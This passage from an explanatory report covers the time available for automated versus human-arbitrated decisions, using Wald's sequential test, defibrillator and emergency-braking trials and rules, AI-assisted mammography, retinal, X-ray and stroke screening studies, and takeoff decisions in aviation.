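The *sequential probability ratio test* is the classic method for deciding when to stop taking readings. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it for inspecting factory goods and published it in 1945. It decides between two hypotheses, here "danger" and "safe".

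1. The designer chooses two error rates: $\alpha$, the share of safe cases that set off a false alarm, and $\beta$, the share of dangers that the test misses.
2. These determine an upper boundary, $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, and a lower one, $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$.
3. After each reading $x_i$, the software divides the probability of that reading in a dangerous case, $p_1(x_i)$, by its probability in a safe case, $p_0(x_i)$. It adds the logarithm of the result to a running total:

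$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

4. If the total reaches the upper boundary, the system acts. If it reaches the lower one, the system clears the case. Otherwise the software takes another reading.

The boundaries limit the error rates because any series of readings that ends at the upper boundary is at least $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. Such series occur in a share $1-\beta$ of dangerous cases, so they can occur in at most about $\alpha$ of safe ones.

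Suppose a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in safe cases and 1 in dangerous ones. Each reading $x$ then adds $x - 0.5$ to the total, which is 0.5 on average if there is danger. For error rates of 1%, the boundaries are at plus and minus 4.6. Here is one possible run in a dangerous case:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
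| Reading | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Added | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The system acts after the eighth reading. On average it takes about 9 readings (4.6/0.5), or slightly more in practice because the total usually overshoots the boundary. Reducing error rates a hundredfold, to 0.01%, moves the boundaries to 9.2 and only doubles the average, to about 18 readings.

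A test with a fixed number of readings would need 22 for error rates of 1% and 56 for error rates of 0.01%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates takes fewer readings on average than the sequential test. But in the 1% example, roughly 7% of dangerous cases take more than 20 readings, so a sequential test can miss a deadline, as a human arbiter can.

Confidence also depends on how common danger is, not just on the error rates, and rarer dangers need more evidence. If half of all cases are dangerous, a total of 4.6 means 99% confidence that there is danger. If only 1% are, the same total means 50% confidence. To reach 99%, the total then has to be 9.2, which again takes about 18 readings.

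### When more readings don't help

The calculation assumes that the errors in the readings are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the variance comes from an error that is the same in every reading, such as one caused by a smear on a lens. Averaging removes the rest of the noise but not this part, so the error rate can't fall below about 5.7%, even with unlimited readings.

Software that treats the readings as independent will still reach its boundaries and stop. When the boundaries are set for a 1% error rate, its actual error rate is about 8%. Tightening them to 0.01% makes the system take about twice as long but lowers the actual rate only to about 6%, while its designers believe they have made it a hundred times more reliable.

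A wrong model can be worse. Suppose the sensor encounters something that is neither of the two things it was designed for, and the readings average 0.5. The total then drifts up and down with no trend until it reaches a boundary by chance, usually after a few dozen readings. It is equally likely to reach either boundary, and the system reports the same confidence as it would if the model were correct. Because this takes longer than usual, a designer could treat a long run without a decision as a warning sign and have the system use the fallback action.

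### Stopping when the situation gets worse

If waiting does harm, the best error rate depends on how fast the harm builds up. Let $h$ be the probability that harm occurs during one reading, and suppose that this harm costs as much as a wrong decision. Raising both boundaries by a small amount $\delta$ takes about $\delta/0.5$ more readings, which adds $h\delta/0.5$ to the probability of harm. It lowers the error rate $e$ by about $e\delta$. More evidence is therefore worthwhile until

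$$e \approx \frac{h}{0.5} = 2h$$

With the sensor above and equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases, this gives:

| Harm per reading | Best error rate | Average readings | Harmed while waiting | All bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 17 | 0.17% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 12 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | about 2% | 7 | 7% | 9% |

In the bottom row, requiring a 0.01% error rate would more than double the wait and cause far more harm than the extra accuracy prevents. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so high stakes don't justify giving the automated stage more time, just as they don't justify a longer wait for an arbiter.

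When a car is approaching an obstacle or two aircraft are on converging paths, the time available is a hard limit. The boundaries should then move closer together as the last moment to act approaches. At that moment, the software has to decide with the evidence it has, and acting has the lower expected loss if the probability of danger exceeds $L_F/(L_F+L_M)$, the same threshold as for suspending a computer account.

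### Implantable defibrillators and the MADIT-RIT trial

An *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD) monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms from the heart's lower chambers with a shock or a short burst of small electrical pulses (*antitachycardia pacing*). A patient can lose consciousness within seconds, so there is no time to ask a doctor. But fast rhythms from the upper chambers are usually less dangerous, and mistaking them for lower-chamber rhythms can lead to a painful and useless shock.

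The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether ICDs acted too soon. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012), it included 1,500 patients, with an average age of 63, who received an ICD as a precaution. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three settings, which differed in how long the device waited before treating a fast heart rhythm.

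| Heart rate, beats per minute | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The average follow-up was 1.4 years.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
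| Patients with appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

The drop in inappropriate treatment is large and convincing. The drop in *appropriate* treatment is more surprising, because in those cases the device had correctly recognised a rhythm from the lower chambers. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower rhythms stop by themselves, and notes that patients did not have more adverse outcomes. Waiting gives an ICD more evidence and also gives the rhythm time to stop. Wald's test doesn't account for the second effect, because it assumes that the danger stays the same while the readings come in.

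The deaths are harder to interpret. The risk of death at any given time was 55% lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group (95% interval 15% to 76%). In the delayed group it was 44% lower, but the interval ran from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase. The delayed group is the better test of waiting, and the high-rate group's stronger result isn't really evidence about time, because that group's devices also left a range of heart rates untreated.

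The trial recorded only 71 deaths, and its main question was about inappropriate treatment. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that the researchers pointed to the small number of deaths and suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks might mean less damage to the heart muscle. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating" and raised the possibility that pacing does harm too. Two years later, Kutyifa, Olshansky and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, still described the cause of the reduction in deaths as incompletely evaluated.

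Doctors could change the settings without settling that question. In an editorial published with the trial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic urged them to wait for certainty instead of favouring quick treatment. ADVANCE III, a 2013 trial with 1,902 patients, compared devices set to treat after 30 of 40 beats were fast with devices set to treat after 18 of 24. The longer wait reduced treatments by 37% but made no significant difference to deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) noted that the trials that established ICDs as a precaution used varying settings, and that the best settings remained poorly defined.

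In 2015, the Heart Rhythm Society and its partner organisations in Europe, Asia and Latin America recommended that ICDs fitted as a precaution wait at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats before treating, and treat only at a rate of 185 to 200 beats per minute or higher. These recommendations follow the direction of MADIT-RIT but don't adopt its 60-second delay. They don't automatically apply to patients who have survived a cardiac arrest, whom MADIT-RIT didn't study.

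### External defibrillators

An *automated external defibrillator* (AED) is the kind of defibrillator found on the walls of stations and offices. A bystander attaches two pads to the patient's chest, and the device decides whether the heart rhythm requires a shock. The bystander may have to press a button to deliver the shock but usually can't judge the rhythm, so the AED is still a single-stage system.

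The American Heart Association's 1997 recommendations for these devices set separate targets for different rhythms:

| Rhythm | Target |
|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic activity in the lower chambers), except when very faint | Shock in more than 90% of cases |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a very fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | Shock in more than 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock in more than 99% |
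| No electrical activity, and other rhythms that shock doesn't help | No shock in more than 95% |

In screening terms, the top two rows are sensitivities and the others are specificities. The device may miss one case of fibrillation in ten but may shock fewer than one normal heart in a hundred. Tolerating more missed cases than wrong shocks makes sense even though untreated fibrillation kills, because a missed case gets another analysis after about two minutes of chest compressions, while a shock can't be undone. But the second analysis may miss it too, because the signal may still be hard to recognise.

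The evidence behind such targets can also be weaker than the percentages suggest. The recommended minimum is 100 recordings of normal rhythm. If a device makes no mistakes on 100 recordings, the formula for rare errors shows with 95% confidence only that it wrongly shocks fewer than 3% of normal hearts.

The longer an AED takes to analyse the heart rhythm, the longer the patient usually goes without chest compressions. Compressions distort the signal, so the bystander usually has to stop them during the analysis, which typically takes 5 to 15 seconds. Very little blood reaches the brain and heart during that pause. An ICD can monitor a rhythm for 12 seconds without interrupting anything, but a patient who needs an AED has already collapsed and depends on the compressions. Some newer AEDs filter out the distortion and analyse the rhythm while compressions continue, which makes the trade-off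 less severe.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic braking system must decide to brake while the car still has room to stop. On a dry road, a car braking at 0.9 g (0.9 times the acceleration of gravity) needs 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 80 km/h. It must therefore start braking at least 0.63 seconds before impact at the lower speed and 1.26 seconds at the higher one. At higher speeds, the system has to decide while the obstacle is farther away and harder to recognise.

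If the car starts braking 0.15 seconds too late, it hits a stationary obstacle at about 20 km/h from an initial 40 km/h, and at about 28 km/h from 80 km/h. That is still much better than not braking, so braking is useful even if the system waits slightly too long to be certain. But braking earlier makes mistaken braking more likely, because the driver may be about to steer around the obstacle until the last second or so.

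In the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to work between 10 and 145 km/h when approaching another vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when approaching a pedestrian. In the test with a stopped vehicle, the car starts five seconds from impact, warns the driver, and must then stop without touching the target. At speeds up to 80 km/h, it must do this without the driver braking. The test also includes runs at 70 to 100 km/h in which the driver brakes about one second after the warning.

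The standard also limits false activation. It tests for this in only two scenarios, which 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists as a steel plate in the road and a drive between two other vehicles. In both, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. The plate is a sensible choice because it is a large metal object that a car can safely drive over. But passing both tests is weak evidence of how often a car brakes for no reason on ordinary roads. To show with 95% confidence that it does so less than once per 100,000 km, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 km of representative driving with no false activations.

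In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, refused carmakers' request to relax the no-contact requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, had cited NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the timing of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. To avoid contact every time, a manufacturer must therefore aim to brake earlier than physically necessary, with less evidence. NHTSA replied that the rule doesn't dictate when braking starts, and that manufacturers are responsible for variation between their own cars.

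The petitioners wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which would have let a car travelling at 40 km/h start braking only 0.04 seconds later. Their other request, to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs, would have mattered more. A car that avoids contact 95% of the time has a 70% chance of succeeding in all seven runs but a 99.6% chance of succeeding in at least five.

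NHTSA had some grounds for optimism in 2024. In tests at 70 km/h by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run had risen from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. In NHTSA's own tests, one vehicle that cost less than the market average had avoided contact in every scenario, although the Alliance noted that it hadn't done so on every run of the hardest scenario.

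By November 2026, NHTSA was less optimistic. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In early tests, 2025 models had still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

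The Alliance, which has challenged the standard in court, makes the opposite complaint. Its head, John Bozzella, argues in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* that without substantial changes the standard will make cars brake unpredictably. This is plausible because a system that must never brake too late will tend to brake too early. But the industry has an interest in weaker rules, and the public figures on false activation aren't enough to determine whether he is right, as NHTSA is still asking for data on it.

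The official figures are mostly counts of complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes a federal investigation, open since May 2023, of certain Freightliner trucks, which are too heavy to be covered by the standard for light vehicles. It began with 18 complaints that trucks had braked when there was no obstacle, in some cases stopping completely in their lane. We can't turn these complaints into a rate, or compare that rate with the crashes the same systems prevented, without knowing how far the trucks had driven and how many drivers never complained.

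### Fixed rules and learned models

ICDs mostly use fixed rules. They count beats, run timers and compare the shape or timing of electrical signals with set criteria. A doctor can change the delay from 2.5 to 12 seconds and know exactly what the device will do differently, which made it possible to compare settings in a randomised trial, MADIT-RIT. Most AEDs also use fixed algorithms, which their makers develop and check on recorded heart rhythms, although researchers have built neural-network versions.

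Emergency braking typically combines both kinds of software. A neural network trained on many images recognises cars and pedestrians, often with help from radar. Conventional code then estimates the time to impact and decides whether to brake. The US standard doesn't require either method, since it tests only the result.

This difference affects how much the system gains by waiting. In the 80 km/h test, about 3.7 seconds pass between the start and the last moment to brake. A camera that takes 30 images a second provides over 100 in that time, far more than the 18 readings that Wald's test needed for a 0.01% error rate. But the images all come from the same camera in the same light, and the same network interprets them. If the network has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry, it may fail on every image. A radar reading could help more than another hundred images, if the radar doesn't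 fail on the same obstacle.

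## Medical diagnosis and screening: minutes to weeks for a decision

Breast screening, in which two people read each woman's mammogram and an arbiter settles the doubtful cases, was a two-stage system long before AI.

### Double reading before AI

Programmes differ in which cases they arbitrate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covers two London centres. One arbitrates only when the two readers disagree, while the other also arbitrates when both want to recall the woman for more tests. Germany follows the second rule, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If either reader finds a case suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, so the two readers can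 clear a woman on their own but not recall her.

In that German study, for every 1,000 women radiologists screened without AI, about 109 cases went to a consensus conference, 38 women came back for more tests and 6 had cancer. The conference therefore cleared about two thirds of the cases it reviewed.

An arbiter can't help a woman whom both readers clear. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers. Screening can miss *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next appointment. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives an estimate that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of these on the previous mammogram.

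### Four ways to use AI

A screening programme can add AI in at least four places:

- *Sorting by risk.* AI scores every case. Two radiologists read the riskiest and one reads the rest.
- *Replacing a reader.* AI and one radiologist read each case, and human arbiters settle the disputes.
- *Clearing normal images.* AI clears the least suspicious cases, which nobody reads.
- *Flagging missed cases.* AI alerts radiologists to suspicious cases that they have cleared.

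The MASAI trial in Sweden tested using AI to sort mammograms by risk. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, about 7% of cases had the top risk score and went to two radiologists. The radiologists saw the score and could switch on the AI's marks after looking at the images themselves.

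Two studies tested replacing one of two human readers with AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI independently read the images of 55,581 women in Stockholm (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). A flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion, so the researchers could work out the result for each combination of readers. Warren and colleagues' study, part of the AIMS project, used old images and records from 45,602 women. It compared the original two readers with the first reader plus AI, and 22 readers working in pairs made new arbitration decisions on the resulting 8,732 cases.

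Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 57% of cases as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists using the software if they cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5% of cases.

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*) followed 10,889 women through routine double reading. Human arbiters then re-examined every case that the AI had flagged but the routine process hadn't recalled.

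The table compares each programme without AI and with it.

| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Cases arbitrated | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 → 6.4 | 1.9% → 2.1% | 3.7% → 3.8% | 44% fewer |
| PRAIM (adjusted) | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% | 11.1% → 11.3% | Not measured |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one reader replaced | 4.5 → 4.7 | 4% fewer | 1.6 points more | 50% fewer |
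| AIMS | 7.6 → 7.8 | 4.2% → 3.9% | 7.6% → 11.6% | 50% fewer |
| GEMINI, extra look only | 9.7 → 10.7 | 11% more | 12.4 points more | 6% more |

(The 50% figures leave out arbitration. The AIMS and GEMINI figures also leave out the roughly one woman in ten whose images fell outside the AI's intended use.)

In both studies, screening found slightly more cancers when AI replaced a reader, though in AIMS the difference could easily be due to chance. *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) describes a Dutch study with a similar result. But the change moves some of the work to the arbiters. Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2023), estimate that the change would save 100,000 readings per 100,000 women and add 1,562 consensus discussions. A discussion would have to take 64 times as long as a reading to cancel the saving.

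The extra arbitration can still be a problem locally. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. If its arbiters had been busy half the time before, they would now receive more cases than they could finish. The time saved is also slightly less than the 40% Warren and colleagues report. They count each arbitration as five readings but leave the original arbitrations out of the baseline. Including them reduces the saving to about 34%.

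### What MASAI shows about interval cancers

MASAI is the only one of these studies that assigned women at random, so it is the best evidence that radiologists find more cancers with AI. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 29% more (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer women have interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, counted 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard screening group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met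 its aim of showing that AI didn't raise the rate by 20% or more. ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the data don't establish a reduction.

Sensitivity, measured against all known cancers, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But the AI group had more known cancers (420, compared with 355). Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number. Most of the 76 extra cancers found in the AI group therefore probably have counterparts in the other group that were still undetected two years later and may be found at the next screen or never. Finding the extra 76 would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93).

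Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43, compared with 59), although Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. The next screening round should be more informative.

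MASAI provides little evidence about arbiters because both groups had consensus meetings at almost the same rate, and the AI changed how many people read each case, what they knew about its risk, and where they looked, all at the same time.

### Letting AI clear normal images

PRAIM is much larger than MASAI but provides weaker evidence, because the radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software. They could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software for the tagged cases and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

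Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 women) than without it (38.4). After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the readers and the tags, the rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 compared with 38.3). The adjusted results held up in several checks, but a result whose direction depends on the adjustment is less convincing than one from random assignment.

The study helps to estimate what would happen if AI cleared cases alone. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 cases as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. If nobody had read these images, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall, or about 94 for each missed cancer. Reading the tagged cases is therefore worthwhile only if missing one cancer is worse than 94 unnecessary recalls plus the work of reading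 about 7,700 cases.

Eisemann and colleagues analysed this scenario with the same adjustments as before. AI would have replaced 57% of the reading work, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group. The detection rate would still have been 17% higher, because the safety net found many more cancers than relying on the "normal" tags would have missed.

The 20 missed cancers may be an underestimate, because the tag could have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 cases that the software rated normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the difference, since radiologists who used the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged cases and 30 seconds on cases with neither a tag nor an alert. But the cancer counts are small, and the difference could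 also come from how radiologists chose their cases.

### When humans overrule the AI

When AI flags a cancer, a radiologist can still reject the alert. In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared on 2,233 cases that a radiologist had judged normal. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

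Radiologists in the MASAI trial had instructions to recall women in the AI's highest risk category, about 1.2% of cases, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that the human decision is important for avoiding false alarms. They are probably right, but the recall rate alone can't show how many of the women who weren't recalled had cancer.

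In ScreenTrustCAD, the consensus discussion cleared 4,286 of the 6,002 women it considered. They had no further tests as part of the study, so it can't show how many cancers the discussion dismissed either. (The study also reports that "AI alone" would have led to 246 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for two radiologists. But the AI's flags still went to human arbiters, so this was not a single-stage system.)

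Some indirect evidence suggests that these arbiters were too sceptical of the AI. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This may be because the arbiters required stronger evidence before they backed the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a broader concern from the original trial, that radiologists too often agreed with the AI when it was wrong and disagreed when it was right.

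Warren and colleagues could count the dismissed cancers in AIMS because they had 39 months of follow-up. The table shows the share of women whom at least one first-stage reader flagged and the share still due for recall after arbitration.

| | Two humans | After arbitration | Human plus AI | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
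| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

(The 100% is true by definition, since the original readers had found these cancers.)

Adding AI more than doubled the share of interval and next-screen cancers that the first stage flagged, but arbitration removed most of the gain. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer: 13 whose cancers the original screen had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with cancers found at the next screen.

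We estimate from the AI's reported sensitivity that it flagged about 105 of the interval and next-screen cancers. The arbiters dismissed 80 of those, or about three quarters. They also dismissed 74% of the AI-flagged healthy women who reached arbitration, so on these difficult cases their decisions barely separated women with cancer from healthy women. This fits poorly with Dolgikh's expectation that an expert and a first-stage channel will rarely make the same mistake.

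The arbiters had some good reasons to be sceptical. Warren and colleagues knew the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place, so some of its correct flags were probably luck. Some of the cancers found at the next screen may also have been invisible three years earlier.

The arbiters could also compare new mammograms with previous ones, which the AI didn't do. Three quarters of the 93 women had older images available, and for about two thirds of those women, the arbiters reported that the older images had changed their decision. The comparison may have misled them, because a slow-growing cancer can look much the same as it did last time, although having information that the program lacks is usually an argument for using an arbiter.

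The arbiters in GEMINI also relied on older images. They cleared 1,290 of the 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged for another look, just over half of them because little had changed since the last mammogram. They recalled the other 55 and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds.

Arbiters had already cleared four of those 11 women, so showing the AI's findings at a second review caught some cancers that ordinary arbitration had missed. The extra work depends on how many arbiters take part. De Vries and colleagues simulated combining this extra review with AI as second reader for cases that both the AI and the first human reader judged normal. The combination would reduce human readings by 31% with one arbiter doing the extra review, but by only 19% with three.

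### What the arbiter adds

Most of these studies compare one whole workflow with another, so they can't separate the arbiter's effect from the first stage's. AIMS comes closest to doing so because it records what the first stage flagged before the arbiters saw it.

If the programme had dropped the arbiters and recalled every woman the first reader or the AI flagged, it would have recalled about 117 more women with cancer and about 3,900 more healthy women. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to almost 13%, which few programmes could manage.

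On these figures, the arbiters spared about 33 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed. This assumes that further tests would have found every cancer, including those that became visible only years later. If we count only cancers that the original screen found, the figure is about 160. Leaving aside the arbiters' time, using them is worthwhile if a missed cancer does less harm than 33 to 160 unnecessary recalls, depending on how many of the cancers further tests would have found.

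AIMS also shows why researchers shouldn't simulate the arbiter. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing the second reader with AI increased cancer detection by 17.7% in a simulation. In AIMS, where real people arbitrated, the increase was about 3% and not statistically significant. The two studies didn't include exactly the same women, but the gap is large.

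The AIMS arbiters knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any patient, which may have changed how they worked. Even in the comparison without AI, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found. A study could better isolate the arbiter's effect by randomly assigning disputed cases to an arbiter or a fixed rule.

### Retinal screening without an arbiter

None of the breast-screening studies let AI clear a woman without a human reader, and ecancer quotes Gommers as saying that MASAI doesn't support replacing health professionals. In screening for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes, software already gives some results by itself. The disease usually develops over years, so there is plenty of time to ask an expert, but many patients never see one.

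IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, screens adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. A clinic worker photographs both eyes, and the software returns one of three results. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should come back in a year, and no doctor has to review the images. If the images are too poor to analyse, the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in 2018 and later cleared others, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

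The pivotal trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care clinics. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A specialist would probably do better, but only for patients who attend the specialist appointment. If fewer than 87% attended, even a perfect specialist would find fewer cases than the software.

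Attendance can be far lower than that. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people with diabetes, only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months, while everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it. But the benefit depends on follow-up, and only 64% of those with a positive AI result went on to see a specialist.

Results in ordinary use can also be worse than in a pivotal trial. A 2021 comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. When clinics in Thailand tried a program from Google, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor in quality to assess. Images that the software cannot assess can therefore lead to many referrals.

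### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. Unlike retinal software, which can report disease by itself, ChestLink may issue a report only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all other images.

A Danish study from 2023 tested a program for this purpose on old X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal images, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. In their original reports, radiologists had identified only 72% of the abnormal images, although they did much better on the critical ones.

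The program could have cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, only 8% of the whole caseload. It would also have cleared 10 abnormal ones, so about 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, despite its 99.1% sensitivity. Most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. In a healthier population, the program could clear more images, and a smaller share of its "normal" reports would be wrong.

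### Stroke

A large-vessel stroke leaves much less time. A clot blocks a main artery to the brain, and brain tissue dies until blood flow returns. A specialist may be able to pull the clot out through a thin tube (thrombectomy). Sending the scan from the software to a radiologist before the specialist would add to the delay.

Stroke software therefore analyses the scan within minutes and sends an alert to the specialist's phone, while the radiologist reads the scan as usual. The specialist still decides on treatment. A false alert wastes a little of the specialist's time, and if the software misses a clot, the radiologist can still find it.

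In a 2023 trial, four stroke centres in the Houston area switched on such alerts at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts shortened the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11 minutes (95% interval 4 to 18). They made no significant difference to whether patients could later live independently, but the trial was much too small to settle that question.

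A 2016 analysis of earlier thrombectomy trials estimated that restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner leaves about 25 more of every 1,000 patients independent. Saving 11 minutes would then help about 19 in 1,000, and a trial would need nearly 20,000 patients to detect such a small difference reliably. By the same estimate, if asking an arbiter for another opinion delayed every thrombectomy by 12 minutes, about 2% of patients would lose their independence. The arbiter would have to improve the outcome for more than 2% of patients to justify the delay.

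## Flight: seconds to minutes for a decision

A pilot whose engine fails late in the takeoff run has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop. No controller or engineer on the ground can help in that time, so either the pilots or the aircraft's computers must decide. Later in the flight, the time available ranges from a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit a hillside to an hour or more when a pilot falls ill over an ocean.

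Nearly all the automation with a record in such emergencies follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than rules learned from data. We can learn a lot from that record about who should decide, but little about how reliable machine learning would be in the same job.

### Stopping or continuing a takeoff

The right response to an engine failure changes at a speed called V1, the *takeoff decision speed*. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still halt on the remaining runway. The paper also defines it as the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue on its remaining engines and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

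The pilot must begin stopping by V1, so the decision has to come earlier. If an airliner gains 5 knots a second and V1 is 140 knots, a pilot who needs two seconds to decide can stop in time only if the alert comes by 130 knots.

The rule is to stop below V1 and continue at or above it. Yet in 58% of the overrun accidents after rejected takeoffs between 1959 and 1990, the crew had wrongly tried to stop above V1, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysis that Inagaki cites. This figure leaves out crews who stopped safely from above V1, so it doesn't show how dangerous such a stop is. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, Balachandran and Atkins report 97 overruns after rejected takeoffs between 1960 and 2000, with more than 400 deaths.

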